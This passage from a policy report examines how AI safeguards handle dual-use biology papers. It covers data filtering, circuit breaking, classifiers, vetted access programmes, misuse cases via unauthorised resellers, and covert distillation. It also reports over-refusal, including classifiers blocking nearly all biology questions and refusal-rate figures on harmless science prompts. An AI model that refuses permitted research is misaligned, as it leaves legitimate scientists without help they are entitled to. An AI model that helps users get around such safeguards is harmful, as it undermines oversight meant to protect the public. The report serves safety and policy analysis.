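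Poorer laboratories would find the upper levels hardest to use because they involve special hardware and secure computers powerful enough to train AI models. Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to pay for a shared platform in the United States, with user fees covering some running costs. Even modest fees could exclude poorer laboratories, and a US platform might not admit many foreign users. According to the *Science* article, as quoted by Newsmax, governments should make sure security rules do not exclude researchers from less wealthy institutions or countries. Free access for approved users would help, as would review committees outside the richest countries.

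US guidance for federally funded data, described in the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), already calls for repositories to be open while protecting sensitive information. The framework goes further by identifying data that would need protection because of what AI might learn from them.

### Altering or removing training data

A paper can stay open to readers while AI developers keep it out of their training data. An early proposal of this type came from chemistry, where people worried that software trained on toxicity data could help someone design a poison. *Censoring Chemical Data to Mitigate Dual Use Risk* (Campbell, Herington and White, 2023) proposes adding random errors to the sensitive part of a dataset and leaving the rest accurate. Others could then share the data and train useful models on them, but the models would make poor predictions about the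 dangerous substances.

The method relies on a standard way of dividing a model's average error. If *y* is the true value and *f* is the model's prediction, which varies with the training data, then

average of (*f* − *y*)² = (average of *f* − *y*)² + variance of *f*.

The first term on the right is the square of the bias, which is how far off the predictions are on average, and the second measures how much they scatter. In theory, errors in the measured property mainly increase the scatter, while errors in the description of the molecule can also add bias. Campbell and colleagues saw this pattern in a simple curve-fitting test. They also tried the method on neural networks, including one trained on real data about a harmless molecular property. Simply leaving out the sensitive data often made the predictions unreliable enough, but gave less control over the result.

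Deliberately putting wrong values in written protocols would do serious damage. A dataset labeled as containing some deliberately wrong values can still be useful for statistics, but a methods section with a wrong temperature misleads everyone who tries to repeat the work, including people developing a treatment. Removing the document from training data avoids this problem because it leaves the published version unchanged.

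O'Brien and colleagues tested removal by training several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on about 550 billion tokens (short pieces of text). They trained one model on unfiltered text and others on text filtered to remove material related to biological threats. The filter first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list. The strict version removed every flagged document, or about 8% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9% in the final phase. A milder version used a small classifier to recheck flagged documents in the final phase, which cut the share removed there to about 5%. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

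The filtered models did much worse on questions about the removed subjects, scoring no better than chance on one type of test, while their general knowledge scores did not noticeably decline. They also remained resistant to relearning the material through about 300 million tokens of further training on related text, far longer than models protected by the other methods tested. The questions covered harmless knowledge related to biological threats, so the study did not measure whether any of the models could help with a weapon.

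O'Brien and colleagues' most important result for extraction is that removing a subject from a model's training data did not stop the model from using a document about that subject. They wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, with a language model's help, and tested models with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract.

The open-book test was deliberately easy. Each question had a single answer that a non-expert could find in the abstract, whereas extracting a protocol may require connecting dozens of details across a paper. A model with little knowledge of the field might misunderstand abbreviations or miss implicit steps, so filtering could still make a full extraction less accurate, though nobody appears to have tested this. The models tested were also small and weak by current standards, and stronger models might work out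 more from context.

Filtering a model's training data helps more when a paper leaves out details, because the model has less knowledge to fill the gaps with. Its output should then stay closer to what the paper contains. This advantage shrinks if the model can search the web for the missing details.

O'Brien and colleagues also tested circuit breaking, a technique that changes a trained model so that its internal processing breaks down on harmful subjects. Models treated this way answered the questions poorly even when given the abstract. Combining circuit breaking with filtering worked better than either alone, but no combination withstood every attack. A model that can't discuss a document on a sensitive subject is also less useful to a vaccine researcher with a good reason to read it.

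Filtering has little effect on open science, because the papers stay public and laboratories don't need new equipment or permission. It mainly affects researchers who want an AI model that understands their field. O'Brien and colleagues found that the models retained school and college biology knowledge, but they left virology and medical genomics out of that test because those subjects overlapped too much with the filtered material. The result therefore doesn't show whether the models would still be useful to a virologist. Scientists without expert colleagues could lose the most, since they may rely more on a general model for advice.

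The amount of text to remove is also uncertain. To avoid missing anything, O'Brien and colleagues deliberately removed too much, and their strict filter took out a far larger share than the 2023 MIT team had proposed. The two shares come from different collections and aren't directly comparable, but a more precise filter would preserve more useful knowledge. Sharma and colleagues suggest using their preprint screener to choose which documents to remove, but it is currently inconsistent, so experts would need to check it first.

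O'Brien and colleagues point out that a model's ability to use supplied documents can be an advantage when a company runs the model on its own servers. The company could filter sensitive material out of the training data and keep it in a separate database for trusted users. Other users would get a model that had not been trained on the material and could not look it up in the database, though they could still attach a published paper.

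## Rules for access to AI systems that read papers

After a paper is published, the company that runs an AI system can still decide how much the system will help someone read it. But a request about a paper reveals very little. A student preparing for a seminar, a vaccine researcher and an attacker might all upload the same file and write "Summarise the methods". A filter that checks only the request will miss a dangerous document because those words are harmless. A filter that also checks the document may detect a sensitive subject, but it can't distinguish between the three users.

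*Know Your Scientist* (2026) argues that AI providers should ask whether they trust the user, not only whether an output is dangerous. It draws on banking, where rules against money laundering require banks to check who their customers are and watch for suspicious transactions. One reason it gives is that software can't reliably predict what a biological sequence will do. Published procedures are easier to judge because their authors usually explain what they made and why, so the case for checking users is weaker for papers. It still applies, because the provider doesn't know what the user intends to do with the procedure.

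### Screening requests, documents and answers

A provider can screen the request, the uploaded document and the answer. Screening the answer is especially useful when someone uploads several papers, because each may look harmless until the model combines them.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes the smaller AI systems, called classifiers, that check for restricted biology tasks and harmful outputs when people use Claude Fable 5. Anthropic wrote rules about what to allow and trained the classifiers on data based on those rules. The classifiers block clearly harmful content, dual-use content and, as a safety margin, some content that is very likely harmless. When they block a request, a less capable model answers instead. In August 2026, that model was Claude Opus 5.

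Handing requests to a weaker model makes sense for tasks that only the best models can do, but extracting information from a clear methods section isn't one of them. A small, cheap model did this nearly as well as the best system on the alloy papers. The weaker model therefore needs its own filters for the most dangerous subjects. Opus 5 has them, but according to *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic designed its classifier to keep novices away from information about known biological weapons, which leaves out a good deal of dual-use research.

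Providers can also limit the detail of answers in a few fields of research. For the alloy paper, a limited answer might explain that heat treatment made the metal harder without listing the temperatures and times, which might be all a student needs. The limit does little to stop someone who can read the values in the file they uploaded, but it does more when the model would otherwise add to the published information by combining several papers or supplying missing steps.

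Even an accurate filter will mostly flag legitimate users, because attackers are rare. Suppose a million people ask about papers on sensitive biology, and ten of them mean harm. A filter that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else will flag about 10,000 harmless people, so fewer than one in a thousand flagged users would be an attacker. These numbers are invented, but any realistic ones would give a similar result. A flag can justify a closer look or a request for identification, but it is very weak evidence that the user means harm.

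Monitoring an account over time gives a provider more evidence than checking each request separately. Anthropic found that some requests looked beneficial individually but showed clear warning signs when its investigators considered them together. This monitoring requires the provider to keep conversations, which may deter laboratories with unpublished results. Anthropic stores conversations with its Mythos models for 30 days by default. It is also developing a system that would run the safety checks on data held in the customer's own infrastructure.

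### Vetting users for fuller access

By late 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had programmes that gave vetted users access to advanced capabilities.

| Programme | What it offers | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Trusted Access for Biology Research | OpenAI's main models, for biology work | Vetted organisations |
| OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind preview | Its most capable model for life sciences research | Eligible organisations worldwide |
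| Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive biology safeguards | Vetted life science professionals |
| Google DeepMind's programme | Advanced capabilities | Vetted users |

OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* sets out the most detailed published rules. Applicants must prove their identity, affiliation and authority to apply for the organisation. The research must fit the institution's mission, and approved uses include vaccine development, public health work, biosafety and supervised teaching. The terms also cover misuse by the organisation's own staff, and refer to channels for reporting misconduct, regular reviews of who has access, and a named person who oversees use of the programme. The organisation must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects misuse, and OpenAI can suspend access without a refund.

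OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind to a small group of business customers in April 2026. *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (Axios, 2026) lists the conditions for access as work to improve human health, legitimate research, and strong security and governance. By June, OpenAI had opened the preview to eligible organisations worldwide (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI updates GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*). OpenAI also sponsors access for vetted outside developers who work on pandemic preparedness (Buntz, 2026, *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense*).

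Anthropic's programme is newer. In late August, the company still limited biologists and chemists to Opus-class models, according to its *Expanding support for scientists*, but it had enrolled the first participants in a Mythos programme it was setting up with the US government. By late November, vetted life scientists could use the latest version of Mythos, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. That page invites researchers to apply but gives no criteria. Google DeepMind's rules are even less clear. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* reports that the company vets users and monitors accounts, but doesn't say who qualifies.

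Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that AI companies could "piggyback" on pharmaceutical companies' existing procedures for handling dangerous biological material. This should work well for large drug companies, which have compliance staff and secure laboratories. A small college or a start-up may have neither, and an independent researcher has no institution to vouch for them. These users are also the least likely to have an expert colleague to ask instead.

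Vetting also confirms a user's identity but not their intentions. A scientist at an approved laboratory could still misuse a model, which is presumably why OpenAI's terms address insiders. But a user who has given a real name and employer has more to lose than an anonymous one and is easier to investigate.

### Anthropic's five biology cases

In September 2026, Anthropic described five cases of possible weapons-related research by working scientists. Most of the projects had links to state institutions or programmes. The company withheld the names of the institutions and countries.

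| Who was involved | What raised concern | What the filters did |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists using an unauthorised platform | A grant application for gain-of-function research on the chikungunya virus at a military institute | Blocked requests for help with the application |
| A researcher with credible institutional ties | Plans to study how avian influenza adapts to mammals | Confined the work to Anthropic's weakest models |
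| A customer of an unauthorised reseller | A grant application on how orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, evade the immune system | Did not block it |
| A researcher in a state-supported programme | Software for designing venom-based molecules, which could become painkillers or paralysing agents | Mostly did not block it |
| A researcher in a national programme | The redesign of toxins, with reports that kept their identities vague | Mostly did not block it |

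Anthropic banned the accounts and used what it had learned to improve its safeguards. In the chikungunya case, it also worked with partners to take down the services that had provided access, and shared its findings with other AI companies and government authorities. The platform's operator returned within days, and Anthropic was still banning linked accounts when it published the report.

The filters allowed most of the toxin work by design, since they target known weapons and this research involved new molecules with plausible medical uses. In the orthopoxvirus case, the classifiers allowed the application because it focused on weakening the virus, though the same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen it.

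These cases are good evidence that trained scientists doing dual-use research will conceal who they are to use frontier models. They used Claude to plan studies, analyse data and write, and for one of them it drafted a complete grant application in about an hour. This fits the idea that trained people gain mainly by saving time. In the avian influenza case, Anthropic judged that the help was limited and mostly clerical because the models were weak. The researcher drew on Claude's knowledge of the scientific literature, but none of the five accounts describes anyone extracting a protocol from an uploaded paper.

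Experts have mostly worried about a different group of users. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) cites a survey of more than 100 national security experts, who said that AI's chief threat was to lower the barrier for less skilled actors and states. Anthropic's cases don't show whether they are right, because untrained users are more likely to state a harmful purpose openly, and filters may stop them before they prompt a longer investigation.

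Anthropic acknowledges that the cases can't show that anyone intended harm. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* quotes an outside expert, Klein, who said that nobody knows whether the research was meant for weapons but that gain-of-function work at a military institution is concerning. Susan Monarez, a microbiologist who reviewed the report before publication, said it supported concerns about "bad actors" covertly using AI. Her description goes further than Anthropic's, which called the people only working scientists.

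The cases also don't show how common such work is. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research projects. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable dual-use potential. The search would have missed any activity that the company hadn't linked to those institutions. Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab* notes that the findings met some scepticism. Outsiders can't check them without the names, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the vetted access it recommends.

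Anthropic concludes that filters can't allow beneficial uses while preventing harmful ones when nobody can reliably identify the user's intent, and that the only safe way to offer frontier biology capabilities is therefore through programmes for trusted users. The cases support the point about filters well but support vetting less clearly, because several of these scientists had plausible projects and the backing of real institutions. A programme that checked only credentials might have admitted some of them. To keep them out, it would have to reject people because of where they work, which would also exclude colleagues doing the ordinary civilian science that made up most of what Anthropic found.

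### How often do safeguards block legitimate science?

Researchers have measured refusals of harmless requests on a large scale, but seldom in science. One collection contains more than 80,000 harmless prompts that models tend to refuse, but none of its ten categories, which include deception, privacy and violence, is for scientific questions. Noever and McKee (2025), in *Forbidden Science*, tried to cover science with 512 prompts.

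| Model | Share of prompts refused |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 73% |
| Grok-2 | 20% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10% |
| Mistral | 0% |

These rates are hard to interpret because some of the prompts could reasonably be refused. A rate of 73% might reflect excessive caution, good judgement or both. About 86% of the prompts concern controlled substances, including medicines, and the rest industrial hazards and chemicals for recycling plastic, so the benchmark reveals little about biology. The models are also several generations old. The results do show how much companies' policies could differ on the same questions.

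When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it blocked almost all biology questions so that it could release the model for other uses sooner. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* describes a swift backlash from AI researchers. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that, in its own tests, an updated classifier passed about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model.

The 85% reduction is a large improvement, but it doesn't show how often the new classifier blocks harmless questions. It would block 30 of every 1,000 if the old classifier blocked 200, but 120 if the old one blocked 800. The update mainly helped students, clinicians and people with everyday health questions. Fable 5 still blocked virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic acknowledged that it was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

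A comparison from later in the year suggests that safeguards have a smaller effect across science as a whole. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research tasks, Anthropic reports scores of 74.6% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 75.3% for its less restricted counterpart, Claude Mythos 5.2, and attributes such gaps to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervene. The 0.7-point difference is small, but an average over many tasks can hide a complete block in one field, such as virology. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* likewise acknowledges that the company's standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers with beneficial aims.

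None of these figures measures how often a safeguard stops someone from reading a harmless paper. To find out, an evaluator could collect several hundred papers that experts had judged harmless, including many from fields close to the sensitive ones, and ask a model to summarise the methods of each. The share of blocked requests would be the false-positive rate. The evaluator would also need to know how many hazardous requests the safeguard misses, because a safeguard that blocks nothing has a false-positive rate of zero.

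### Models that anyone can download

All of these controls depend on a company running the model on its own servers. When a developer releases a model openly, anyone can download a copy and run it on their own computer. The developer can't vet those users, read their conversations or withdraw the copies, and users can remove whatever restrictions came with the model.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open models were about four months behind the best closed ones. If that estimate holds, access rules at the leading companies delay the spread of a new capability by about four months. The delay is still useful because it gives governments and laboratories some time to test the capability and prepare for it.

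The delay may already be over for extraction from plain text. The models that did best on the alloy papers came out in early 2026, so open models would have reached the same level by the summer if their lag in extraction is also about four months. The smallest open models, such as the laptop-sized one that Sharma tested, are still much weaker. Access rules probably restrict more for harder tasks, such as reading crowded figures or working out why an experiment failed.

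Unauthorised copying may shorten the delay further. Developers can train a model on a stronger model's answers, a method called distillation. Anthropic reports that seven laboratories in China have done this covertly with Claude since February. Its research suggests that a model trained this way can gain dangerous biological abilities even if the copied conversations contain little biology, and the original safeguards do not carry over. The company did not publish that research in the report, so the size of the effect is unclear.

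A developer can filter the training data before an open release, but a filtered model can still use a document that someone gives it. Neither filtering nor vetting is therefore much of an obstacle for a user who has an open model and the paper.

### Search tools and publishers' licences

Companies also have some control over how an AI system finds papers. Claude Science, which Anthropic launched in June 2026, combines more than 60 scientific databases and connectors, according to *Anthropic says Claude can run science experiments now* (Buntz, 2026). An earlier product, Claude for Life Sciences, connects to the PubMed index and to laboratory software, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic unveils Claude Life Sciences to transform research efficiency*.

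When a model fetches a paper through a connector, the provider can identify the paper. The provider could leave a few papers out of the results, or notice that one account is collecting everything on a sensitive procedure. This would restrict users' ability to find hazardous papers, which may be where models help novices most. It would also require a list of those papers, which would itself need protection.

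Noever and McKee argue that language models partly avoid a risk posed by search engines, which link straight to detailed sources, because models tend to generalise and leave out technical details. The argument was more convincing in early 2025. Newer models can copy passages from an attached paper word for word, and a model with a search tool can both find the source and extract its details.

Publishers have some influence through text-mining licences, the contracts that allow software to process articles in bulk. A publisher could require an AI company to keep access records, check users' identities or leave out certain methods sections. Access already depends partly on subscriptions. In the test by Al Kalbani and colleagues, a university library's subscriptions nearly doubled the number of articles that the best tool found.

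The same result shows that a restriction would hinder harmless research, since the researchers were only trying to review the literature on a weather pattern. A licence also has no effect on open-access papers or on a reader who uploads a copy they already have. If one publisher excluded a method but others still supplied papers describing it, a search tool would return those papers instead.
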